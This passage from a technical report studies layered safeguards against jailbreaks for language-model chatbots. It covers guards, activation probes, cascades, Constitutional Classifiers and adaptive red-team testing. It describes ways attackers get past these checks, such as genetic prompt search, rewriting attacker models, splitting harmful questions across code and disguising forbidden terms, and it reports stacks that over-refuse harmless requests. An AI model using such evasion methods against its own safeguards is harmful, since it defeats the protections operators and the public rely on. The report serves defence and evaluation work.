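The detectors had different weaknesses. Pictures made to fool one detector fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. He et al. combined the detectors' scores into a single objective and searched for pictures that fooled all three. Attacks made for one layer can therefore fail against another even though an attack on the whole stack succeeds.

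### Seven layers around a language model

In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, reported a detailed test of these ideas on language models. They distinguished three questions that people often confuse when they ask whether defences fail together:

- Can an attacker get the same harmful request past both layers, using a different prompt for each?
- Does the same prompt get past both layers? This is co-failure, and it is what the formula for the joint miss rate describes.
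- How often does an attacker beat the whole stack when attacking it directly?

How well each defence works alone doesn't determine how well they work together. For example, an attacker might be able to find, for every request, one prompt that gets past the first layer and another that gets past the second, but never a single prompt that gets past both.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven layers around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and used the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The layers were:

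- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the model finds improbable
- a token-anomaly check, which looks for odd-looking text without using a model
- a guard model that checks prompts and answers
- two activation probes, one reading an early layer of the network and one a middle layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a perturbation aggregator, which runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority.

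They set the thresholds of the filter, the anomaly check and the probes to block about 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions.

The main attack was a genetic search, which combines sentences around a harmful request, keeps the best combinations and varies them. The search accounted for each defence and ran three times per request. A second attack used another language model to rewrite the prompt based on the target's replies. It typically tried 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, along with false refusals on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts, which are designed to resemble its harmful ones.

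| Defence | Success, genetic search | Success, rewriting model | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Token-anomaly check | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |

The guard gave nearly all the protection against the genetic search. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five layers made no clear difference. Searches against a defence started from prompts already tried on the undefended model, so the two figures of 75% don't mean those layers made attacks easier.

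The guard did much worse against the second attack, although that attack had far fewer tries. The attack succeeded 19% of the time, close to the 22% with no defence. The genetic search produced prompts that the guard could detect as jailbreaks, whereas the rewriting model could make the request itself look harmless. The refusal prompt did nothing against the genetic search, but the rewriting model succeeded least often against it. It might complement the guard, but Alotaibi and Ahmed did not attack that pair, and the refusal prompt had the highest false refusal rate of any layer.

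The likelihood filter is the clearest example of how a layer's strength depends on the attack. It blocked all 100 prompts that ended in a particular computer-generated string of characters, but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the genetic search.

The experiment did not show that any pair of layers was independent, or that any pair shared a special weakness. Leaving out the guard, the correlation between the requests that got past two layers ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair was clearly above 0.62, the average correlation between two separate runs of the same attack on the undefended model. About 71% of the correlation disappeared after allowing for how easily each request succeeded on the undefended model, so the experiment mostly showed that some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others.

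Testing the layers on the same 800 prompts gave another kind of misleading result. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 only because neither blocked anything. Four of the seven layers returned the model's own answer to at least 770 of the prompts. A comparison with the undefended model is needed to tell whether two layers miss the same attacks or simply have no effect.

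When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the whole stack, all seven layers together let through 2.3% of attacks, compared with 3.0% for the guard alone, a difference too small to mean much. They then removed the guard. In the separate tests, 47% of requests had beaten every one of the six remaining layers, so the same share was expected to beat the six combined, but 57% did. The best single layer had let through 65%, so combining them helped, but by less than half as much as predicted. They also attacked four pairs of layers, and none did better than its stronger layer alone. Researchers have beaten other safeguard pipelines stage by stage.

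The prediction was also too optimistic about how many harmless prompts the stack would refuse. Of the 100 harmless JailbreakBench prompts, 60 were refused by at least one layer when the layers were tested separately, but the full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. The refusal prompt and the aggregator both change how the model generates its answer, so together they caused new refusals. On 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal, the predicted refusal rate was 90% and the actual rate was 99.5%. Both collections contain requests that resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but a chatbot that rejects nearly every question near a sensitive subject would be no use to the garden-centre chain.

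A repeat on Llama-2-7b gave a similar result where the team could measure one. That model resisted the genetic search much better, and the search succeeded 15% of the time with no defences. The seven-layer stack stopped all 300 attacks, but it also refused every harmless prompt in both collections. Without the guard, the other six layers let through 6.3% of attacks, more than the predicted 1.3% and the 5.3% that the best single layer let through.

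Both models are small and date from 2023, and all the attacks used a single prompt, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial systems. The grading was also uncertain. In a sample weighted towards difficult cases, a person judged 494 of 618 answers harmful, while the automated graders counted 402. The difference is too small to explain the guard's drop from 74% to 3%, but large enough to affect the closer comparisons. The method also works worst on strong defences, because a layer that rarely fails provides few failures to compare.

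### Layers that complement each other and layers that interfere

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 work, complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, proposed a way to put a number on it:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. Two independent layers count as 2, while two equally good layers that always fail together count as 1.

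Yang applied this to checks on AI agents, which can delete files or publish passwords. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions that the checks should have blocked. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions. Both actually missed 5.2%, so the pair gave as much protection as 1.32 independent layers, and the correlation between their misses was about 0.43. Using judges from different companies helped little.

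Combining one of the judges with fixed rules that search the text of an action for known patterns worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions. Together with the judge they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if the two layers' misses were independent, probably because a pattern search and a language model tend to miss different cases. However, Yang had too little data to establish independence, and no attacker was adapting to the checks. Someone who knows the rules can write a dangerous action that matches none of them. The rules also missed 53% on a set of cases they did not target, which involved cloud services and similar systems.

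Improving one layer did not always improve the whole stack. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, with referrals to a person counted as misses. But the extra rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Yang also found that layers could rank differently depending on how referrals were counted. One judge's miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if it did not. The lower figure is fair only if someone reads the referrals in time.

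Layers can also interfere with each other. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences against indirect prompt injection in 65 combinations of one to four layers. Without any defence, the agent completed 80% of its tasks when nobody attacked it, and 13.3% of attacks succeeded. One four-layer stack reduced attack success to zero, but the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks, so the attacks may have failed partly because it could hardly do anything.

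A lighter stack used two different defences, one that marked where outside text began and ended and one that restricted the available tools. It completed 77.5% of tasks and let through 0.4% of attacks. When Chen and colleagues designed attacks for each stack, both let through 8%. The heavier stack therefore prevented far more legitimate work without stopping any more of those attacks.

In one set of tests, the team attributed 30 of the heavier stack's 38 failed tasks to layers interfering with one another. For example, one layer might remove text from a document as suspicious, and a later layer might then reject a legitimate action because the text that justified it was missing. Repairing such conflicts raised task completion from 5% to 35%, with no successful attacks in the original test, but completion was still far below the lighter stack's rate.

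### Choosing the layers

The most useful measure of a new layer is how many attacks it catches that the rest of the stack misses. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the two best detectors may not make the best pair, and recommended measuring detectors separately on each type of attack. Suppose half of all attacks use role play and half use ciphers, and an operator can choose two of these detectors:

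| Detector | Role play missed | Ciphers missed | Average missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| B | 4% | 16% | 10% |
| C | 30% | 2% | 16% |

If the detectors fail independently within each type, A and B together miss about 1.5% of attacks, while A and C miss 0.5%. An attacker who chooses the more effective type can succeed 2.9% of the time against A and B, using ciphers, but 0.6% of the time against A and C, using role play. The operator should therefore pair A with C, even though C is the weakest detector on average.

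The experiments suggest some further rules:

- Run the same attacks on the undefended model. In the Llama-2 tests, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but almost none of those would have worked anyway.
- Look for layers that use different kinds of evidence. A second language model with the same job as the first may add little, even if another company made it.
- Test against more than one kind of attack before relying heavily on one layer. The guard looked nearly complete until a different attacker tried it.
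- Set a false refusal limit for the whole stack and measure the assembled system. Adding up the layers' separate results can miss refusals that only the combination causes.
- Remove layers that add cost without catching anything new.

To meet its threat model, the garden-centre chatbot needs an attack success rate below about 1 in 585,000 per try. Six independent layers that each missed 10% of attacks would let through one in a million. To keep total false refusals below 0.5%, each of the six layers could wrongly block only about 17 of the 20,000 harmless questions a day. But the protection would be far weaker if the layers were as correlated as Yang's judges, four of which were worth about 1.65 independent layers when referrals counted as misses. Four layers this correlated, each with a 10% miss rate, would let through about one attack in 45.

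The chain couldn't easily verify the one-in-a-million figure either. Even showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 585,000 would take about 1.75 million independent tries without a success. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made a similar argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, saying that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low.

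Limiting the number of tries would make the target easier to reach. If account suspensions left the attacker about 125 tries instead of 30,000, the stack could let through up to about 1 attack in 2,400 and still keep the chance of any success below 5%. Testers could check that rate with roughly 7,300 tries. But the suspensions depend on the guard's flags, so a prompt the guard misses gets past both defences, and the attacker can keep using the account.

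## Keeping the cost of several defences low

Nearly all the requests that a defence examines are harmless, so harmless users and the operator bear most of its cost. That cost takes four forms:

- Computing. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that having a comparably capable model check every interaction could double the cost of running a chatbot. A large guard also needs its own memory on a graphics processor (GPU), even when it has nothing to check.
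- Delay. A guard that runs before the model keeps the user waiting. If another company hosts the guard, the request also has to travel there and back.
- False refusals. Customers who get no answer may give up or go elsewhere.
- Staff time. At two minutes each, 200 alarms a day take nearly seven hours to read. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026), which deals with medical assistants, counts the disruption that false alarms cause clinicians among the main costs of a filter.

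A guard that needs less computation sometimes also works better. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two guards on the same examples, a small one that only returns a label and one that writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning did not improve accuracy, and when both guards had to keep false alarms very low, the small one caught far more harmful text. Na cautions that current tests may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning.

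### Running a cheap check first

A cascade runs a cheap check on all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a costlier check. If the first check costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and a share e of requests goes on to the second, then

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

If the second check uses 1 unit of compute, the first uses a third of that, and only the 5% of inputs that look suspicious get the second check, the average is 0.33 + 0.05, or about 0.38 units per input. The first check accounts for 87% of this, so the best way to save more is to reduce the compute it uses. If it used 0.01 units, the average would be 0.06.

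A cascade saves much less computation when the first model often has low confidence and passes the input to the second. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a cascade with a first guard of 147 million weights and a second of 8 billion. Passing 43% of prompts to the larger guard gave a score of 77.4 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, and passing on 62% raised it to 81.1. If computation is proportional to model size, passing on 62% saves only about a third of the computation needed to run the larger guard on every prompt. Ordinary traffic would probably need fewer second checks than these test prompts, because less of it is harmful.

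Operators also need to check flagged requests a second time because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack, and the first check flags 95% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless requests. Out of ten million requests, it would flag 95 of the 100 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. If operators blocked everything it flagged, fewer than 1% of the blocks would be correct. If a second check confirmed 95% of the flagged attacks and only 1% of the flagged harmless requests, operators would block about 90 attacks and 100 harmless requests, so nearly half of the blocks would be correct.

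Kramár and colleagues allowed for this when they set their thresholds. They weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate, and 25 times as heavily as the false alarm rate on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks.

### Where to set the first threshold

In a cascade, the second check runs only on inputs that the first one flags, so an attacker has to fool only one of the two checks, rather than both as in a veto stack. If each check independently misses 10% of attacks, a veto stack misses 1% of them, while a cascade misses 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

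The cascade does better on false refusals. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, the veto stack refuses about 2% of them and the cascade 0.01%. Co-failure raises the veto stack's miss rate but lowers the cascade's. If both checks miss exactly the same attacks, the rate goes from 1% to 10% for the veto stack and from 19% to 10% for the cascade.

An operator should therefore set the first check's threshold according to how many attacks it misses, and let the second check filter out false alarms. To do this, the operator collects successful attacks, lowers the threshold until the first check sends nearly all of them to the second, and then measures how much ordinary traffic it sends too.

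Suppose the first check costs a third of a unit per input and the second costs one unit. At a strict threshold, the first check sends 90% of attacks and 1% of traffic to the second. At a loose threshold, it sends 99% of attacks and 10% of traffic. The second check misses 5% of the attacks it receives. The strict cascade therefore costs an average of 0.34 units per input and misses 14.5% of attacks, while the loose one costs 0.43 units and misses 6%. The loose threshold costs about a quarter more but prevents more than half of the misses. An operator that can't afford to send 10% of traffic to the second check needs a better first check, because a stricter threshold would save money only by letting more attacks through.

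### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed account of how a company reduced these costs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It permitted explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Language models used the list to write training examples for two classifiers, and the team varied the examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. One classifier checked the prompt, and the other scored the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), so the system could display an answer as the model wrote it and stop if it became harmful.

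The prototype was designed to put protection first. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that got detailed answers to all ten of Anthropic's questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by Anthropic's estimate. None succeeded, though some got partial answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a public service.

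Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added, using a sample of the participants' prompts. With safety training alone, 14% of the prompts got a harmful answer. The prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier brought it down to 0.5%. The 14% was already low, probably because participants had toned down their questions to get past the classifiers.

For the next version, the team added many more examples of permitted content and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping the whole system's false refusals below set limits. In automated tests, jailbreak success fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, and by more on chemistry questions. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.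 According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

### Reading both sides of the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor published in January 2026, describes two ways around the earlier design. An attacker could scatter a harmful question across harmless-looking text, such as the functions of a computer program, and ask the model to reassemble it. The attacker could also have the model answer in disguised terms, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", which looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the answer. These tricks also made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, one such attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. The gap between the two results worried the team because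 it suggested that attackers could find a disguise that reduced accuracy less.

The team replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. This made the safeguards use 50% more compute, so the team next built a cascade of checks, and then a version whose first check was an activation probe. The table compares the four systems. A serious weakness is a jailbreak that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

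| System | Relative computing cost | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second. The team set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests, and it passed about 10% of traffic to the second. Anthropic explains that many false alarms were acceptable at the first stage because a flag led to a closer check, not a refusal. The first stage used about 77% of the total compute, as the formula predicts for these figures.

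The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A more efficient second classifier would have cut compute by a factor of three without a cascade, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

Attackers found serious weaknesses in the cascade at almost the same rate per attempt as in the exchange classifier. But each weakness took them 33 hours on average, less than for the exchange classifier, whose one universal jailbreak took 100 hours. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The cascade may therefore have been easier to break. The comparison is weak, though, because the exchange classifier had only two known weaknesses, participants reported their own hours, and Anthropic had changed some of the questions and rewards.

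### Reusing the model's own activations

A first check with a probe takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that probing every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small guard model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

The probe for Claude depended on two changes to its training. The first averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not block an answer. The second concentrated the training loss on the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. Each training conversation had a single label, so without this change the probe would have learned to treat the harmless openings of harmful conversations as suspicious. On stored jailbreaks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Its scores also matched that classifier's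 less closely than two classifiers' scores matched each other, and combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% to the larger classifier. The decision then uses a weighted average of both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. Anthropic ran this system in the background for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it would have refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation used by Claude Opus 4. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, attackers found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak.

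The cost reduction is well established, but the gain in protection is less certain. If discoveries are independent, 198,000 attempts would turn up at most one weakness about half the time at the cascade's rate, and about 12% of the time even at the rate for separate prompt and answer classifiers.

Google DeepMind used a similar approach to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. The system allows a prompt that scores below the lower threshold, blocks one that scores above the upper threshold, and sends anything in between to a language model. A cascade that passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. One setting beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini.

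The weighted error can hide high miss rates on particular kinds of attack. A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe, which looks for the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, missed only 3% of these, but it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Flash. A cascade could catch some of these, but only if its lower threshold were low enough to pass them on. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They also tested only prompts, not answers.

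A probe needs little computation, but it can still slow down a service. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measured the slowdown with a model running on four GPUs for 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of those GPUs, the service's output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per GPU was then about 20% lower.

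The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. In replays of recorded attacks, it reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attackers had not known about the probe, and at least one attack still worked for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. Ordinary language models also did better than the probe on single requests when false alarms had to be rare.

An operator can avoid the delay by running the probe alongside the answer instead of holding the answer back, but the warning may then arrive after the user has read something harmful. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents free software that supports both arrangements on models that operators run themselves. The operator also has to choose whether to allow or block an answer when the probe takes too long. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out that the protected model has to start processing a prompt before the probe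 can read anything so, unlike with a guard on prompts, the operator pays for that work even for blocked prompts.

### Choosing a combination by protection, usefulness and delay

Most small operators will assemble their defences from ready-made parts. Luo and Han's *CASCADE* study tested combinations of guards, which formed veto stacks despite the study's name. Luo and Han first discarded the combinations that most reduced the quality of ordinary answers. They then compared the rest by attack success, guard size and added delay, and recommended one combination for each of three priorities.

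| Priority | Layers | Fall in attack success | Change in answer quality | Total size of guards | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low memory | Two guards on prompts | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion weights | None |
| Usefulness | Two guards on prompts, two on answers | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 seconds |
| Security | Two guards on prompts, a safety reminder, three guards on answers | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 seconds |

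Adding more weights brings quickly diminishing returns. A single guard with 86 million weights reduced attack success by 54.0% and answer quality by 0.8%. Adding a guard with 7 billion weights brought the reduction in attack success to 86.7%. The combination chosen for usefulness needs another 28 billion weights to increase that reduction by about eight percentage points.

Luo and Han repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model. The low-memory combination reduced attack success by 90.4% and the usefulness combination by 92.3%. On 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the low-memory combination refused 1.2% and the usefulness combination 8.0%. But the usefulness combination reduced the quality of ordinary answers by only 1.9%, compared with 6.3% for the low-memory combination. The better choice therefore depends on what an operator's users ask. A shop that gets many questions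 about pesticides has more reason to worry about the usefulness combination's higher refusal rate. None of the attacks were designed to beat these defences, so the reductions in attack success may be smaller against a determined attacker.

### A budget for the garden-centre chatbot

Under its threat model, the garden-centre chain must keep false refusals below 100 a day among 20,000 harmless questions and the chance of any successful attack below 5%. The prices and detection rates below are invented, but the chain could repeat the calculation with its own measurements.

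1. The first purchase is a guard that reads each prompt and answer together. It runs on a rented GPU at $2 an hour, or $48 a day. At a strict threshold, it catches 80% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless questions, which is 80 a day. A cheap check in front of it would save nothing, because the GPU costs the same however many questions the guard reads. That would change if the chain paid for each check, or had enough traffic to need several GPUs.
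2. The second purchase is a closer look at whatever the guard flags, by a larger model that costs one cent per check. The chain can now lower the guard's threshold so that it flags 95% of attacks and 2% of harmless questions. The larger model therefore checks about 400 harmless questions a day, for $4, and wrongly upholds 5% of those flags. It also upholds 95% of the flags on real attacks. The system now misses about 10% of attacks instead of 20%, and false refusals fall from 80 to 20 a day. The customers whose questions get a second look wait longer, but they are only 2% of the total.
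3. The third purchase is account control. The chain suspends an account after five upheld flags and requires a verified phone number for each new account. It needs the second check first, because suspending customers on the guard's flags alone would punish too many harmless ones.

Without account control, the attacker's 30,000 tries would get about 2,900 prompts past the filters. Even if the model itself refused 99% of those, the attacker would almost certainly succeed at least once. With suspensions, 20 accounts get only about 11 prompts past the filters in total, and at the same refusal rate the chance of any success falls to about 10%. If phone verification limits the attacker to five accounts, the chance falls to about 3%, which meets the target.

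The chain could also add a probe that sends more exchanges to the second check. Suppose the probe flags 60% of the attacks that the guard misses and another 3% of harmless questions. Second checks would cost $6 more a day, false refusals would rise from 20 to 50, and someone would have to train and maintain the probe. With suspensions but no phone verification, the probe would cut the attacker's chance of success from 10% to 7%, a much smaller reduction than verification gives. The chain should therefore add verification and leave out the probe, because it will then have met its target and the probe would more than double its false refusals.

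All of this assumes that attempts are independent. Real attempts are not, so the chain also needs a testing budget. Its filters cost about $19,000 a year, while Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the bounty programme for its prototype alone.

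## Testing the whole system against attackers who adapt

Testing a system only with known attacks, such as old jailbreaks, is of little use because it shows only how the system copes with people who have never studied it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a similar weakness in random testing. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a test of a million inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

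### How published defences have fared

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Each defence's designers had claimed that it withstood white-box attacks. Athalye and colleagues beat six completely and one partly. The two whose results held up were both forms of adversarial training, and one of them was Mądry and colleagues' method.

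The seven defences that failed had obfuscated gradients, meaning that the attack could not calculate a useful direction in which to change the picture. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A tiny change almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack cannot make progress, although adversarial examples still exist. A tester can find them by keeping the rounding when classifying the picture but ignoring it when calculating the gradient. If the defence alters pictures at random, the tester averages the gradient over many random versions. One such defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, but averaging the gradient reduced that to zero.

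Another of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 30%, while adversarial training alone achieved about 50%. Adding the encoding had made the model easier to attack, because the attacks used in training were too weak to make it much more robust.

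Almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless got past all 13 defences they examined, using only well-known techniques. Designers had often reused an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defence, without reworking it for their own. Complicated defences often depended on one or two parts, and many defences combined with adversarial training were again weaker than adversarial training alone.

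*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 12 defences for language models and got past all of them, in most cases with success rates above 90%. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. One model trained to resist prompt injections let through 2% of a fixed list of attacks but 96% of adaptive ones. Another defence let through 76% of attacks when the attacker knew nothing about its design and 95% when the attacker knew all of it.

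Of the 34 defences in these three reviews, only two kept the protection their designers had claimed. The 34 are not a random sample, since the later two reviews chose defences to illustrate different ideas. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that took. They report that stacking detectors did not solve the problem, but they mostly attacked defences one at a time, so their results are weaker evidence about a complete commercial system. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

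### A test procedure

An operator can avoid most of these mistakes by testing in a fixed order.

1. Write down the threat model and the attacker's budget before testing starts, including tries, computing power and hours of expert time. Assume that the attacker knows how every layer works. Carlini and colleagues accept small secrets, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker can't work them out from the system's answers.
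2. Run the test attack on the undefended model, as when choosing layers. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) lists attacking a similar undefended model among its basic checks.
3. Remove one layer at a time, and let the attackers adapt again after each removal. They can't just replay the prompts that beat the full system, because those prompts already get past every layer and would make each one look useless. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time against the full system, 14% without the guard on answers and 2% without a spelling filter. The operator can probably drop the filter. With 1,000 independent tries per test, the margin of error on the 2% is about 0.9 percentage points either way, so small differences mean little.
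4. Attack the assembled system, with every layer on and set as it will be for customers. Separate tests can mislead, as when Alotaibi and Ahmed's six layers let through more attacks together than those tests had predicted. If the testers run several attacks on each input, they should count it as safe only if it survives all of them.
5. Use kinds of attack that nobody used in building the defence, and include human attackers. On a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues found that automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public contest, taken together, succeeded every time.
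6. Measure false refusals on harmless requests that nobody used to train the layers or set their thresholds. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, the garden-centre chain would need about 600 ordinary questions without a single false refusal, or a larger sample with a few. The settings must be the same as in step 4. Otherwise the chain could report the attack success rate of a strict system and the false refusal rate of a lenient one.

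If the operator changes a layer afterwards, the attackers need a chance to study the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to testing a model on held-out data.

### Signs of a faulty test

A low attack success rate can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak. For image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a weak attack:

- Accuracy does not fall to zero as the perturbation budget grows without limit. An attacker with no limit can replace the whole picture, so every defence should fail.
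- A much larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.
- An attack that takes one step works better than one that takes many.
- An attacker who can't see the weights does better than one who can. The designers of thermometer encoding had evidence of this in their own results. Adversarial examples copied from another model cut accuracy to 67%, but their white-box attack had left it at 80%.
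- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

Free text has no perturbation budget, but some of these checks still apply. Attacks should succeed more often as the attacker gets more tries, and knowing the defence should not make an attacker do worse. Testers also need to check the grading. Nasr and colleagues found that automated graders can be fooled like any other model, so they verified successful attacks by hand. A test that passes all these checks can still miss an attack, so testers can report at most that they tried hard to break the system and failed.

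### Cost to break

Since testers can't show that no attack exists, some of them estimate what it would cost to find one. In the simplest version, an attacker tries candidate attacks at random until one works. If each candidate costs c to test and a share p of them work, then

average cost to break = c / p

If each test costs $4 and 2% of candidates work, the attacker spends $200 on average to find one that works. If 1,000 candidates all fail, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of candidates work. The attacker's average cost is then at least about $1,300, but it could be far higher, and there may be no working attack.

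An operator gains when attacks take more effort, because some attackers will give up and others will make enough failed attempts to get caught. But the extra effort doesn't show that a defence can't be broken. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defence more robust. Nasr and colleagues similarly think that a defence offers no real security if a day of computing on a GPU cluster can break it.

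Attackers can also reuse an attack that someone else has found, without repeating the search. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 and reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skilled attackers got past the model's built-in safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts. One public jailbreak, written for the model's predecessor, still worked without any changes.

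### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI also runs the AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks models by how much it costs to break them. In July 2026, its testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. For an attacker interested only in cyberattacks, breaking Grok cost $24. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), anyone looking for one in the same way would probably have to spend more than $14,000.

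Timm and colleagues, who described the method in August, used 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested a sample of these combinations in three stages to save money. They first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each area, such as chemical weapons. If it worked on at least half of the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 new ones from that area and then on the full set of 72, where they applied the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

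A skilled attacker would pay less than these prices. When an experienced tester chose the combinations, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% for Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of randomly chosen combinations. The tester mostly exploited the same weak areas that the random search had found.

The counts may also be too low, because the automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful answers in a sample that people had checked. If they missed that share of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. They missed about a third of the successful answers on biological weapons, so even a jailbreak that always worked would typically score only 67% there. The miss rate probably varies between jailbreaks, and Grok's previous version had ten universal jailbreaks in biology, but the graders' misses may partly explain why Grok 4.5 had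 none.

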